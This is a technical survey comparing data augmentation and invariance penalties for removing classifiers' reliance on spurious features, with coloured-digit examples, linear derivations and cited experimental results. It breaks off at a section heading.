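# Invariance penalties and data augmentation as ways to remove a model's reliance on spurious features

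## Spurious features and the two ways of training against them

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. Training reduces its errors on the examples, and any property that correlates with the label can help with that, even if it is unrelated to the task. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture. A classifier can get most of these cows right by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Developers who know which property is causing the problem have two common remedies. They can train on copies of the examples in which they have altered that property, or they can train on the same copies and also add a term to the loss (the number that training makes small) that grows whenever the model responds differently to an original and its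 copy.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a test case that much of the later research uses. They took MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Then they tinted every image red or green, with red matching the label for the high digits and green the label for the low ones. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test images. A rule based on colour alone would score about 85% in training and 10% at test. After ordinary training, their network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. A network given the same images in greyscale scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling for shape, so the shapes could be learned.

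The shape of the digit is the core feature in this task, meaning a property of the input that should determine the output. Colour is a nuisance feature, meaning it should not affect the output. It is also a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data. A model takes a shortcut when it uses a spurious feature instead of the core feature or alongside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their performance, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The problem also arises in text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that detects diagnoses in patient records from several hospitals. Hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their doctors write, so writing style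 predicts the diagnosis in training but is useless at a new hospital.

### Why ordinary training does not favour the core feature

In the coloured-digit training data, colour predicts the label correctly more often than shape does, so a model that uses colour has a lower training loss. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) includes this advantage in its definition of a spurious feature, which in training carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and in deployment carries none.

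A shortcut can also form when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious feature adds nothing. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, proved that the training loss cannot separate the two in that case. In their version of the coloured digits, each of the ten digits has its own colour in every training image, and the model must produce a tone whose pitch depends on the digit. Write e for the digit and μ(e) for its tone. The intended predictor recognises the digit and outputs μ(e). The shortcut predictor reads the colour, looks up the digit e′ that has that colour in training, and outputs μ(e′). In training e′ always equals e, so the two predictors give the same outputs and have equal loss. With random colours, the shortcut predictor's average squared error exceeds the other's by the average of ‖μ(e′) − μ(e)‖². After ordinary training, their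 model produced the right tone for every image with the usual colours and for 16.0% of the images with random ones, where guessing gives 10%.

A few exceptions in the data can lead a model to favor the core feature over the spurious one. In a simpler simulation by Xu and colleagues, the error on shuffled data was 0.1816 when the spurious feature always tracked the core feature, and 0.0026 when it did so with a strength of 0.95.

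When the training loss doesn't determine which feature a network uses, the choice depends largely on which feature is easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on objects whose shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. They could then decode colour from the internal layers of one network almost without error, but shape much less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease of extraction "availability" and vary it separately from how well a feature predicts the label. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, their networks relied on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, the networks relied on the more available feature even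 if it predicted the label less well.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed this process mathematically in a two-layer network. The core feature is whether two bits agree, so neither bit helps alone, and the spurious feature is a third bit. They proved that gradient descent learns the spurious bit first, exponentially fast, and that its growth hinders learning of the core feature. The full proof requires the spurious bit's correlation with the label to approach perfect as the inputs get longer. For weaker correlations, they give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the spurious one.

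### Counterfactual pairs

To remove a shortcut one needs a statement of what its absence would look like. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply the usual one. Let Z be the nuisance feature, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z and everything else stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

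f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from inputs that have probability zero. The two inputs X(z) and X(z′) are a counterfactual pair: a red 7, say, and the same 7 in green. In a test of a sentiment classifier, the pair might be a review that mentions "tasty Mexican food" and a copy that mentions "tasty Indian food". Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply the idea to open-ended answers, with pairs of prompts that differ in characteristics such as the demographic group they refer to.

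A model that gives every image the same label is fully counterfactually invariant, so counterfactual invariance is only worth having together with accuracy. The definition also takes the choice of Z as given. According to Veitch and colleagues, the analyst must judge whether a film's genre may influence a prediction about its reviews, and the answer depends on the application.

### The two objectives

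Take a training input x with label y, and let x̃ be an edited copy with the same label and a different value of the nuisance feature. Write ℓ(x, y; θ) for the loss on one example of a model with parameters θ. In the notation of Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, lightly adapted, augmentation-only training minimises the average loss over original and copy:

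L_aug(θ) = ½ ℓ(x, y; θ) + ½ ℓ(x̃, y; θ)

The alternative adds an invariance penalty:

L_pen(θ) = ½ ℓ(x, y; θ) + ½ ℓ(x̃, y; θ) + λ · D(r(x; θ), r(x̃; θ))

Here r is some response of the model, D is a distance that equals zero when the two responses agree, and λ is the penalty weight. Training averages either expression over all the examples. With λ = 0 the second objective becomes the first, which allows a matched comparison, an experiment that keeps the edited copies fixed and changes only the penalty.

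To see what the extra term does, suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the red 7 and 0.70 on the green 7, while another gives it 0.8155 on both. Under the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), the first model has losses of 0.051 and 0.357, which average 0.204. The second has a loss of 0.204 on each copy, so L_aug is the same for both models, although only the first depends on colour. If D is the squared difference between the two probabilities, L_pen adds 0.0625λ to the first model's total and nothing to the second's.

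The size of λ limits how much difference can remain after training. A model that gives all classes equal probability has zero penalty, so its total is just its average loss. The model that minimises L_pen cannot have a higher total, so its average penalty is at most that loss divided by λ. Huang and colleagues prove this for their own penalty. With K equally common classes, the limit is log K / λ, or about 0.07 for two classes and λ = 10. The limit applies to the training pairs, and only if training reaches the minimum, which it seldom does in practice.

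Researchers take the distance at different points in the model:

- Output probabilities: Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, penalises the divergence between a language model's answer probabilities for a question and for a copy with placeholders instead of variable names. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses a similar term over every pair of prompt templates.
- Internal representation: Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, test a method that minimises the distance between a model's internal activations on a clean prompt and on the same prompt with a biasing cue.
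- Loss value: Huang and colleagues penalise (√ℓ(x, y; θ) − √ℓ(x̃, ỹ; θ))², which still makes sense when the edit changes the correct answer from y to ỹ.
- Gradient: a penalty can also act on the derivatives of the loss, as in *Fishr* (2021), which matches the variance of gradients across groups of data and not within pairs.

These conditions are not equally strict. If the output probabilities agree on every possible pair, the model is counterfactually invariant by definition. Requiring agreement in an internal layer that feeds all the later ones is stricter, and guarantees the same outputs. Requiring equal loss is weaker, because with three or more classes, two images can have the same loss while the model spreads the remaining probability differently over the wrong answers.

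### Penalties that compare groups

Some well-known penalties do not use pairs. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with the coloured digits, compares groups of data from different conditions, which they call environments. Their training data has two environments, and no image has to appear in both colours. For each environment, the method multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared gradient of that environment's loss with respect to w. The gradient is zero when making the model more or less confident would not lower that loss.

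*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. A model that uses only colour should give odds of 4 to 1 in the group where colour is right 80% of the time, and 9 to 1 in the group where it is right 90%. No single level of confidence is correct for both groups, so the penalty stays above zero. Shape is right 75% of the time in each group, so odds of 3 to 1 are correct for both. On the full images, invariant risk minimisation raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%. Huang and colleagues reached about 72% on a close variant of the task with pair-based penalties, but they note that the comparison may be unfair because invariant risk minimisation has no access to pairs.

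Veitch and colleagues propose another group-based penalty, which compares the distribution of the model's outputs between values of Z. The causal structure of the data determines whether to make this comparison across all the data or within each label. Every counterfactually invariant model satisfies the correct version of the penalty, but some models that are not invariant can satisfy it too. For example, if recolouring raised a model's score on half the images and lowered it on the other half, the two distributions could still match. A pair-based penalty would count each of those changes.

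The group-based methods don't require anyone to make edited copies. Feder and colleagues point out that these methods instead need a record of the nuisance feature for each example, or data from several labelled environments. They warn that this information may be even harder to obtain than edited copies, although copies of text can be hard to make too. Even a fluent writer would find it difficult to turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" constant.

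### Where researchers disagree

Both pair-based remedies can leave residual dependence, meaning that the spurious feature still affects the model after training. There are three views of what determines how much dependence remains.

Fully removing a model's reliance on a spurious feature takes a penalty as well as augmentation. With coloured digits, for example, the originals stay in the training set and their colours still predict the label. Minimizing the average loss over originals and augmented copies doesn't stop the model from treating the two differently. Huang and colleagues found that training on coloured digits with augmentation alone did no better than a coin flip at test, while using the same copies with a penalty gave about 72% accuracy.

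The opposing view is that the improvement comes mainly from editing the feature and that the penalty adds little. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods when every copy had a label, and Yu attributes most of the improvement in language models to the paired copies.

The remaining view is that both methods fail on spurious features and values that the edits do not cover, and that the most important factor is coverage, the share of the spurious features and of their values that the edited copies vary. Xu and colleagues proved that if several spurious features each predict the label perfectly, a model that is invariant to all but one of them can still base its output on that one.

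## The case for a penalty: why augmentation can leave part of the shortcut

In augmentation-only training, the spurious feature still predicts the label in the original examples, and no term in the loss compares them with their augmented copies. Relying slightly on the feature therefore improves the model's predictions on the originals more than it worsens them on the copies, which lowers the average loss. On this view, more data and longer training won't remove the shortcut completely, because the model with the lowest possible loss still uses it.

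### A linear example

A linear regression example shows this with exact numbers. The label is y = x + ε, where the core feature x and the label noise ε are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from x alone is x, with a mean squared error of 1. The spurious feature is s = y + η, where η is independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so in training s tracks the label more closely than x does. The model predicts y as vx + ws, where w, the weight on the spurious feature, should be zero.

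Least squares chooses the weights that leave the prediction error uncorrelated with both features, which means solving two equations:

v·Var(x) + w·Cov(x, s) = Cov(x, y)

v·Cov(x, s) + w·Var(s) = Cov(s, y)

In the original data, Var(x), Cov(x, s) and Cov(x, y) all equal 1. Var(y) is 2, so Cov(s, y) is 2 and Var(s) is 2.25. The equations become v + w = 1 and v + 2.25w = 2, which give w = 0.8 and v = 0.2. Ordinary training puts four times as much weight on the spurious feature as on the core feature.

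Augmentation now adds a copy of each original with the same x and y but a new, independent s of the same variance. In the copies, s has zero covariance with x and with y, so across the equal mix of originals and copies, Cov(x, s) drops to 0.5 and Cov(s, y) to 1. The equations become v + 0.5w = 1 and 0.5v + 2.25w = 1, which give w = 0.25 and v = 0.875. These are the weights with unlimited data, so more examples would not change them.

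The losses show why w stops at 0.25. A model that ignores s has an error of 1 on originals and copies alike. With w = 0.25, the error is 0.594 on the originals and 1.156 on the copies, for an average of 0.875. More generally, if v takes its best value for each w, the average loss is

1 − w + 2w²

The −w term lowers the loss when the model uses s, and the 2w² term raises it. When w is small, w² is much smaller, so a little reliance on s always lowers the loss overall. Using s helps because the labels are noisy, and in the original examples s carries information about the noise ε that x cannot supply. If ε were zero, x would predict y perfectly, and w would be zero even after ordinary training.

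Adding more copies lowers the weight. If a share p of the training data has a random s, both covariances shrink by a factor of 1 − p, and the weight becomes

w = (1 − p) / (2.25 − (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.8 at p = 0 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, as before, then 0.045 at p = 0.9 and 0.004 at p = 0.99. It reaches zero only at p = 1, when no originals remain. (With squared loss, a random s adds 2.25w² to the error, so full randomisation is itself a kind of penalty.)

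An invariance penalty works on the equal mix without discarding anything. The model's outputs on an original and its copy differ by w(s − s̃), where s̃ is the copy's value of the spurious feature. The two values are independent and each has a variance of 2.25, so the squared difference averages 4.5w². Adding λ times this to the loss gives

1 − w + (2 + 4.5λ)w²

which is smallest at w = 0.25/(1 + 2.25λ). With λ = 1 the weight is 0.077, and with λ = 10 it is 0.011. A finite penalty also leaves a remainder, because the benefit is still proportional to w and the cost to w². The penalty only makes the cost steeper. But steepening it is cheap by comparison: to match λ = 10 with copies alone, a developer would need about 41 of them for every original.

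| Training | Weight on x | Weight on s | Error when s is unrelated to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.200 | 0.800 | 3.080 |
| Equal mix | 0.875 | 0.250 | 1.156 |
| 90% randomised | 0.996 | 0.045 | 1.005 |
| Equal mix, λ = 1 | 0.962 | 0.077 | 1.015 |
| Equal mix, λ = 10 | 0.995 | 0.011 | 1.000 |

A more flexible model can keep more of the shortcut than a linear one, because it can learn to distinguish originals, where s tends to lie close to x, from copies, where it doesn't. If all the variables are normally distributed, the best possible predictor for the equal mix estimates the probability that an input is an original, and relies on s more when that probability is higher. At x = s = 0, its output changes by 0.46 for each unit of s, nearly twice the linear model's 0.25.

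### A proof for a penalty on the loss

Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for their own penalty, DAIR (data augmented loss invariant regularization), which compares the square roots of the losses on an original and its copy. In their regression problem the label is again y = x + ε, but the spurious feature equals the label exactly in the originals. In the copies it is s = ay + n, where a sets how much of the link survives the edit and n is random noise. At test time s is always zero. With unlimited data, augmentation-only training leaves this weight on s:

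w = 2(1 + a)σ_ε² / [(1 − a)²σ_x² + 2(1 + a²)σ_ε² + 2σ_n²]

Here σ_x², σ_ε² and σ_n² are the variances of x, ε and n. In the simulation, a was 0.5 and the variances were 1, 0.25 and 0.1, so the formula gives a weight of 0.70 on s and 0.48 on x. The test error is then 0.52, about twice the 0.25 that the label noise makes unavoidable. When the labels are noisy, the weight on s vanishes only in special cases, such as when the noise in the copies is unlimited, or when a = −1 and the copies reverse the link so that it cancels out across the pair.

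With DAIR, the weight w on s goes to zero as λ grows, and the weight on x goes to 1. In the limit of infinite λ, the two losses in nearly every pair must be equal. For squared error, the square root of the loss is the absolute error, so the model's absolute error must be the same on the original and the copy. The noise n changes the copy's prediction at random unless w is zero, so w must be zero.

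The proof depends on that noise. If a = 0.5 and the copies contain no noise, a model that outputs 4s/3 predicts 4y/3 on each original and 2y/3 on its copy. Its errors are y/3 and −y/3, so the losses match and the DAIR penalty is zero, even though the model uses only the spurious feature. Its average squared error would be 0.14, lower than the 0.25 of a model that uses only x. A penalty on the difference between outputs would rule this model out.

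Huang and colleagues extended the result to many core and spurious features, where augmentation still fails to reach the best weights except in special cases. They also showed that weight decay, a common penalty on all large weights, doesn't correct this. It shrinks the weight on the core feature along with the weight on the spurious one.

Their coloured-digit experiment fits this result. Test accuracy was 32.7% after ordinary training, 29.6% with randomly coloured copies added, and 73.1% with both the copies and DAIR. The flexible predictor in the linear example suggests why random colours alone did not help. A copy could be any colour, so a pure red or green digit was almost certainly an original, and the network could keep using colour for those images while using shape for the rest. The test images were all red or green, so it could use colour for them too.

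Huang and colleagues also tried copies that were red or green. Augmentation then scored 40.9% and DAIR 72.6%. But the colours of these copies still predicted the label, so this comparison shows what a penalty can do with weak edits and gives little evidence about randomising colour.

Another of their tests used only the digits 6 and 9. Turning a 6 upside down makes it look like a 9, so each training image had a copy rotated by 180° with the opposite label. The test images were rotated by up to 60°, which the network had not seen in training. Augmentation generally lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training, even on upright digits. DAIR was the only method that beat ordinary training at 45°. A penalty on the difference between output distributions did poorly, as expected, because the two images have different correct labels. This is evidence that comparing losses can work even when the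 correct outputs differ. It isn't direct evidence about shortcuts, because rotation did not predict the label in the original images.

The square roots in DAIR also mattered. When the penalty was the plain difference between the two losses and λ was large, the model's accuracy on the same test fell to chance. If the losses are 9 and 4, the plain difference is 5, but the squared difference between the square roots is only 1. If they are 1 and 0, both penalties equal 1. DAIR is therefore weak early in training, when losses are high, and grows relatively stronger as the network learns. With the plain difference, the penalty dominated from the start, and the network ended up treating all images alike before it had learned to classify any.

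The advantage of the penalty depended on how good the copies were. In an experiment with rotated digits, the copies covered a narrower range of rotations than the test, and DAIR with copies of only 10% of the training images did better than augmentation with copies of all of them. When the copies covered the full range, augmentation alone did very well and DAIR added nothing. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is true of well-designed augmentation in general.

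In an earlier paper, *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured invariance by the largest distance between a model's output distributions under any two edits. They concluded that models trained on edited copies without a penalty learn limited invariance, even when their accuracy is equally high. They also proved, under several assumptions about the edits and the model, that a model's error under the worst edit is at most the sum of three terms: its training error, the total distance between its outputs on originals and on the worst copies, and a term for the complexity of the model and the amount of data. A penalty lowers the distance term directly. The bound shows that a small distance is enough for robustness, but it doesn't show that augmentation alone fails to achieve a small distance.

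### Fewer weights to estimate

With limited data, some residual dependence comes from chance. A feature with no real relation to the label will still correlate with the label noise in a small sample, and regression will give it some weight. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, worked out how much this costs each method in linear regression. Their consistency method fits the labels of the originals under the strict condition that every copy gets the same output as its original, which corresponds to an unlimited λ. Its expected excess risk is

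(d − d_aug)σ²/N

and that of augmentation-only training is

(d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N

Excess risk is the squared gap between the model's predictions and those of the true linear relation, averaged over the originals and copies. N is the number of originals, d is the number of input features and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The edits move the inputs in d_aug independent directions. If each edit acts on separate features, d_aug is the number of features the edits change. The quantity d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and measures the extra label noise that augmentation-only training fits.

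Each weight that regression has to estimate adds σ²/N to the risk. The consistency condition rules out any reliance on the directions that the edits change, leaving d − d_aug weights to estimate. Augmentation-only training still estimates all d weights. The copies usually help estimate the weights on the edited features, but each copy has the same noisy label as its original, so it helps less than a new example would.

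Yang and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 30 features, only five of which affected the label, and 50 training examples with a noise variance of 1. Their edits left some features alone, doubled others and reversed the sign of the rest. The excess risk under consistency was 5/50, or 0.1, when the edits changed all 25 irrelevant features, and 0.2 when they changed only 20. The risk of augmentation-only training also depended on the kind of edit. If the edits only reverse signs, any noise that a feature fits in the originals cancels against the copies, so d′ is zero and the two methods have the same risk. Doubling adds about 0.9 to d′ for each feature, so doubling all 25 would raise the risk to about 0.54. The simulated risks matched the theorem.

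Both formulas shrink to zero as N grows, but the weight of 0.25 in the earlier linear example stays the same however much data there is. That is because s contains the label noise by construction in that example. In this theorem, the label noise is unrelated to the features, so any link between an irrelevant feature and the label arises by chance in the sample.

Yang and colleagues cover that harder case in a separate result. They divide the input into an invariant part, which determines the label, and an environmental part, which depends on the label in the training data but behaves differently in deployment. If the edits vary every direction of the environmental part and leave the invariant part unchanged, the consistency condition drives the environmental weights to exactly zero. Training with augmentation alone leaves them nonzero, and the resulting extra error grows without bound as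 the environmental features get larger in deployment.

They also derived bounds for a two-layer network. When each original has one copy and the edits change all but one dimension, the error bound scales with √(d/N) for augmentation and √(1/N) for consistency. Comparing upper bounds gives weaker evidence than the exact formulas for regression, because both true errors could be well below their bounds.

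### Edits that change the right answer

An edit may also alter core features. If a colour change makes a ripe fruit look unripe, the copy carries the wrong label, and training on it teaches the model a false relation. Yang and colleagues showed that in linear regression, such edits give augmentation a bias that no amount of data removes. The excess risk of their consistency method goes to zero with more data if λ has the right finite value. An infinite λ would force the model to ignore the core features that the edit altered.

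In a simulation of this problem, the label depended on 10 of 30 features, and the edits added noise to between 20 and 30 of them. Adding noise to 20 did no harm because those were the irrelevant features. Adding it to 24 also affected four features that the label depended on, but the consistency penalty, with its weight λ tuned to about 3.2, still did better than augmentation.

The method has this advantage because it fits labels only on the originals and uses the copies only in the penalty. The objective L_pen fits the copies' labels as well, so it would still train on the wrong ones. A developer who suspects that some edits change the answer would have to drop the copies' labels from L_pen to get the same advantage.

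Yang and colleagues then compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained the same network on 10,000 labelled images, with seven randomly altered copies of each (for example, cropped, flipped or recoloured), and averaged the results over five runs. Augmentation reached 69.40% accuracy on the standard test images. The consistency method reached 62.82% with λ = 0, where it does not use the copies, 68.63% with λ = 1, 70.56% with λ = 5, 70.52% with λ = 10 and 68.65% with λ = 20.

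The penalty helped more with fewer copies per image. With one copy, augmentation alone scored 67.92%, and adding the consistency penalty raised this to 70.06%. With 15 copies the scores were 69.30% and 70.31%, so one copy with the penalty scored higher than 15 without it. But when the researchers applied ten transformations in a row to each copy, the penalty lowered the score from 69.66% to 68.95%. They believe that these heavier edits changed what some images showed, and that the penalty forced the model to give the same prediction for images that no longer had the same right answer.

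These results support the claim that a penalty makes better use of a limited number of augmented copies. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the test images came from the same source as the training images and the researchers had not planted a spurious feature. An accuracy gain of one or two points on such images could come from better use of a small dataset, without changing how much the network relied on any particular nuisance feature.

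### Making a shortcut harder to learn

Training may stop before a network reaches the lowest possible loss, so what the network learns first also matters. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue that augmentation works largely by changing the order in which a network learns features. In their example, which also uses cows and grass, blurring black-and-white images, without colour cues, weakens the fine texture of grass more than the outline of a cow. This makes the grass harder to learn and gives the cow's features a better chance of dominating training.

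They proved a version of this for a two-layer network in which each class has several true features, some common and some rare. Without augmentation, the network learned the common features and memorised the remaining examples by their random noise. Once it classified every training example correctly, further training did little to teach it the rare features. Augmentation that made all the true features equally common let the network learn them before it could memorise the noise.

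The argument for spurious features is only a proof sketch. Early in training, a spurious feature grows at a rate that depends on how much more often it appears in one class than in the other. Augmentation that narrows this difference slows the growth. If some of the difference remains, the feature can still grow, and whether the network ends up relying on it depends on how quickly the true features become dominant.

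Shen and colleagues tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. They added a row of random pixels to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. In one version of the training, they shifted only this row, by up to two pixels at random on each pass through the data. When the cat and dog rows started well apart, the shift never made them overlap, so the row's position still identified the class. Even so, the shift improved accuracy on test images without a row. They write that augmentation "does not eliminate the existence of spurious features" but makes them harder to learn.

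The test images had no added row, so accuracy measured how well the networks had learned to recognise cats and dogs, and only indirectly how strongly they would have reacted to a row in the wrong place. Shen and colleagues did not try a penalty. A penalty on the same copies would have compared rows only a few pixels apart, so a network that checked whether the row was in the upper or lower half could have satisfied it completely.

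## The case that editing the feature does the work

In the linear example, the weight on the spurious feature reached exactly zero once every training input had a random value for that feature. The case for augmentation builds on this result. If nothing in the training data links the feature to the label, the ordinary loss already rises whenever the output changes with the feature, so a separate penalty would penalize the same dependence twice.

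### The penalty inside the squared loss

Take one training example with label y and make many copies of it that differ only in a randomly drawn value of the nuisance feature. Let f_i be the model's prediction on copy i, and f̄ the average of these predictions. The error on copy i is

y − f_i = (y − f̄) − (f_i − f̄)

Squaring this and averaging over the copies gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is proportional to the average of f_i − f̄, which is zero, so

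average of (y − f_i)² = (y − f̄)² + average of (f_i − f̄)²

The average loss over the copies is therefore the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. Suppose the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.9 on half of the copies and 0.7 on the rest. The average squared error is 0.05, of which 0.04 comes from the mean prediction of 0.8 and 0.01 from the variance. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit the identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on ensembles, where several models make predictions for one input. The same algebra applies here, where one model makes predictions for several versions of an input.

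The variance term is an invariance penalty, since it is zero only if the model gives every copy the same output. Its weight is fixed at 1. The squared difference between the model's outputs on two independent copies averages twice the variance, so adding an explicit penalty on that difference with weight λ raises the variance term's weight to 1 + 2λ. With λ = 10, the same variation adds 21 times as much to the loss.

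With full randomisation, the extra weight does not change which model is best. Because the copies' values are random, f̄ depends only on the rest of the input. A model that always outputs f̄ has the same first term as the original model and no variance, so its loss is lower unless the original model was already invariant. This is true at a weight of 1 or 21. (The argument assumes that the network can represent its own average. A linear model can, and a large network can come close.)

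*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this. It compares three ways to make a multi-layer linear network invariant: augmentation, a penalty, and a constraint that builds the invariance into the network. Under squared loss, augmentation and the constraint led to the same global optimum, and a penalty with a suitable λ performed very similarly. Augmentation needed four times as many training samples as either alternative, so the penalty's advantage here was that it took less computation.

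### What changes with other losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, and Wood and colleagues give an exact version of the identity for that loss. The mean prediction becomes a normalised geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the copies receive for each class, taking the nth root, where n is the number of copies, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The variance becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from that mean to the individual predictions.

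The earlier model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a red 7 and 0.70 on a green 7 had an average loss of 0.204. The normalised geometric mean of those two predictions is 0.869, which has a loss of 0.140. The remaining 0.064 comes from the disagreement between the predictions. Augmentation alone therefore favours a model that outputs 0.869 for both colours.

The plain error rate does not split this way. If a model misclassifies two of three copies, its error rate is 2/3, but a model that gave all three the majority answer would have an error rate of 1. Variation in a model's answers across copies can therefore improve accuracy when its typical answer is wrong.

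Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, extend the analysis to smooth convex losses. They study kernel classifiers, which apply a linear rule to a fixed set of features φ(x). They approximate the average loss over edited copies by two terms:

loss at the average features + ½ · (curvature of the loss) · (variance of the output)

The first term makes the model less sensitive to the edit by averaging the features of all the copies. The second penalises the remaining variance in the output, weighted by half the curvature of the loss. For squared loss the curvature is always 2, so the weight is 1, which recovers the exact identity. For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so the weight is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and about 0.005 at p = 0.99.

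Under logistic loss, the built-in penalty fades as the model becomes confident, while an explicit penalty on the output before it is converted to a probability keeps its full weight. Under full randomisation, the model with the lowest possible loss is still invariant, but without the explicit penalty, training that stops early could leave more variation. An explicit penalty could therefore help even when the edits are perfect.

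Dao and colleagues tested the approximation with rotated, cropped and blurred images. On MNIST, predictions made using both the averaging and variance terms disagreed with the truly augmented model's 6 to 9 times less often than predictions made using the variance term alone. With LeNet, a small image network that learns its own features, the averaging term gave nearly the same model as training without augmentation. They suggest that the variance penalty may be the dominant effect in such networks, which would mean that augmentation works there mostly as a penalty. Their theory does not hold exactly for deep networks, and the approximation assumes that the edits change the features only slightly, which may not be true of changing a digit from red to green.

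### When invariance identifies the right predictor

The identity shows that full randomisation makes a model invariant, but the model also has to be accurate. Xu and colleagues, whose coloured digits each had a matching tone, prove that under certain assumptions the best invariant model is the intended one.

In Xu and colleagues' causal model, an event e, such as a cup hitting the floor, affects both a video and its sound. The scene c, such as the distance to the microphone, also affects the sound, and the trained model receives c as an input. The nuisance feature n, such as the colour of the cup, affects only the video. In the training data, n may predict e perfectly. Let μ(e, c) be the average sound for a given event and scene.

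The proof assumes that the average sound depends only on e and c, and that the video contains enough information to recover both e and n. Any predictor's expected squared error is then its average squared distance from μ(e, c), plus a constant for noise in the sound. If a predictor ignores n, its output depends only on e and c, so it can equal μ(e, c), which minimizes its error. The invariant predictor with the lowest training error is therefore the intended one. It also has the lowest error of any predictor when the test data break the link between n and e. An invariant predictor has the same error in training and at test, as long as events and scenes are equally common in both.

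The theorem assumes that the edits change only the nuisance feature and cover every shortcut feature, and that the network is flexible enough to represent μ. Xu and colleagues describe the result as close to a consequence of the definitions, and they give no guarantee for a finite λ, a finite dataset or a real training run. The theorem applies to any method that reaches the set of invariant predictors, so it gives no reason to prefer a penalty.

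### Labelled copies against a consistency term

Xu and colleagues then compared ways to remove a model's reliance on the nuisance value. They simulated eight events and eight nuisance values, represented video and sound as short vectors, and made the nuisance value predict the event perfectly in training. They trained one model on original videos and edited copies, with the correct sound as the label for both. Another model had sound labels only for the originals, plus a penalty on the difference between its outputs for each original and its edited copy. They randomised the nuisance value at test and averaged the results over five training runs.

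| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.1827 |
| Labelled copies | 0.0012 |
| Penalty on outputs | 0.0011 |
| Labelled copies and penalty on outputs | 0.0011 |
| Penalty on an internal layer | 0.0140 |

Labelled copies and the output penalty gave statistically indistinguishable results, and using both did no better than using the penalty alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that the edit matters, not the form of the loss, and do not claim the penalty as their contribution. However, the test had little room to show a difference, because random noise in the simulated sounds contributes about 0.0009 to every error in the table, and both methods had removed nearly all the error that any method could remove.

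The internal penalty did about 12 times worse than the output penalty, although exact agreement in an internal layer would guarantee the same output. In a separate test that penalized each layer in turn, the error was 0.0827 for the first layer, 0.0979 for the second, 0.0018 for the third and 0.0010 for the output. Xu and colleagues found that penalties on earlier layers left a trace of the nuisance feature that later layers could still use. This is probably because a finite penalty shrinks the internal difference without removing it, and later layers can then enlarge it again. Having edited pairs is therefore not always enough, because they may help little if the penalty is applied to the wrong layer.

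Training without edited pairs did much worse. When two groups of training data linked the events to different nuisance values, ordinary training had a test error of 0.0810 and invariant risk minimisation had one of 0.0816. The penalty on edited pairs had a test error of 0.0010 in the same comparison, without using the group labels. A design that generated the sound and reconstructed the video from one shared internal code also failed, with an error of 0.1515 in the original single-group setting.

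The penalty had an advantage when few videos had a matching sound as a label. Augmentation needs a label for every copy it trains on, but the output penalty compares two predictions, so it can also use unlabelled videos. When Xu and colleagues reduced the labelled share from 100% to 2%, the error rose from 0.0012 to 0.0055 with augmentation and from 0.0011 to 0.0036 with the penalty, which left augmentation's error about 1.5 times as high. Because the penalty was applied to more edited copies in this test, the result shows the value of unlabelled data. It doesn't show that a penalty works better than augmentation on the same copies.

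### Originals in the mix

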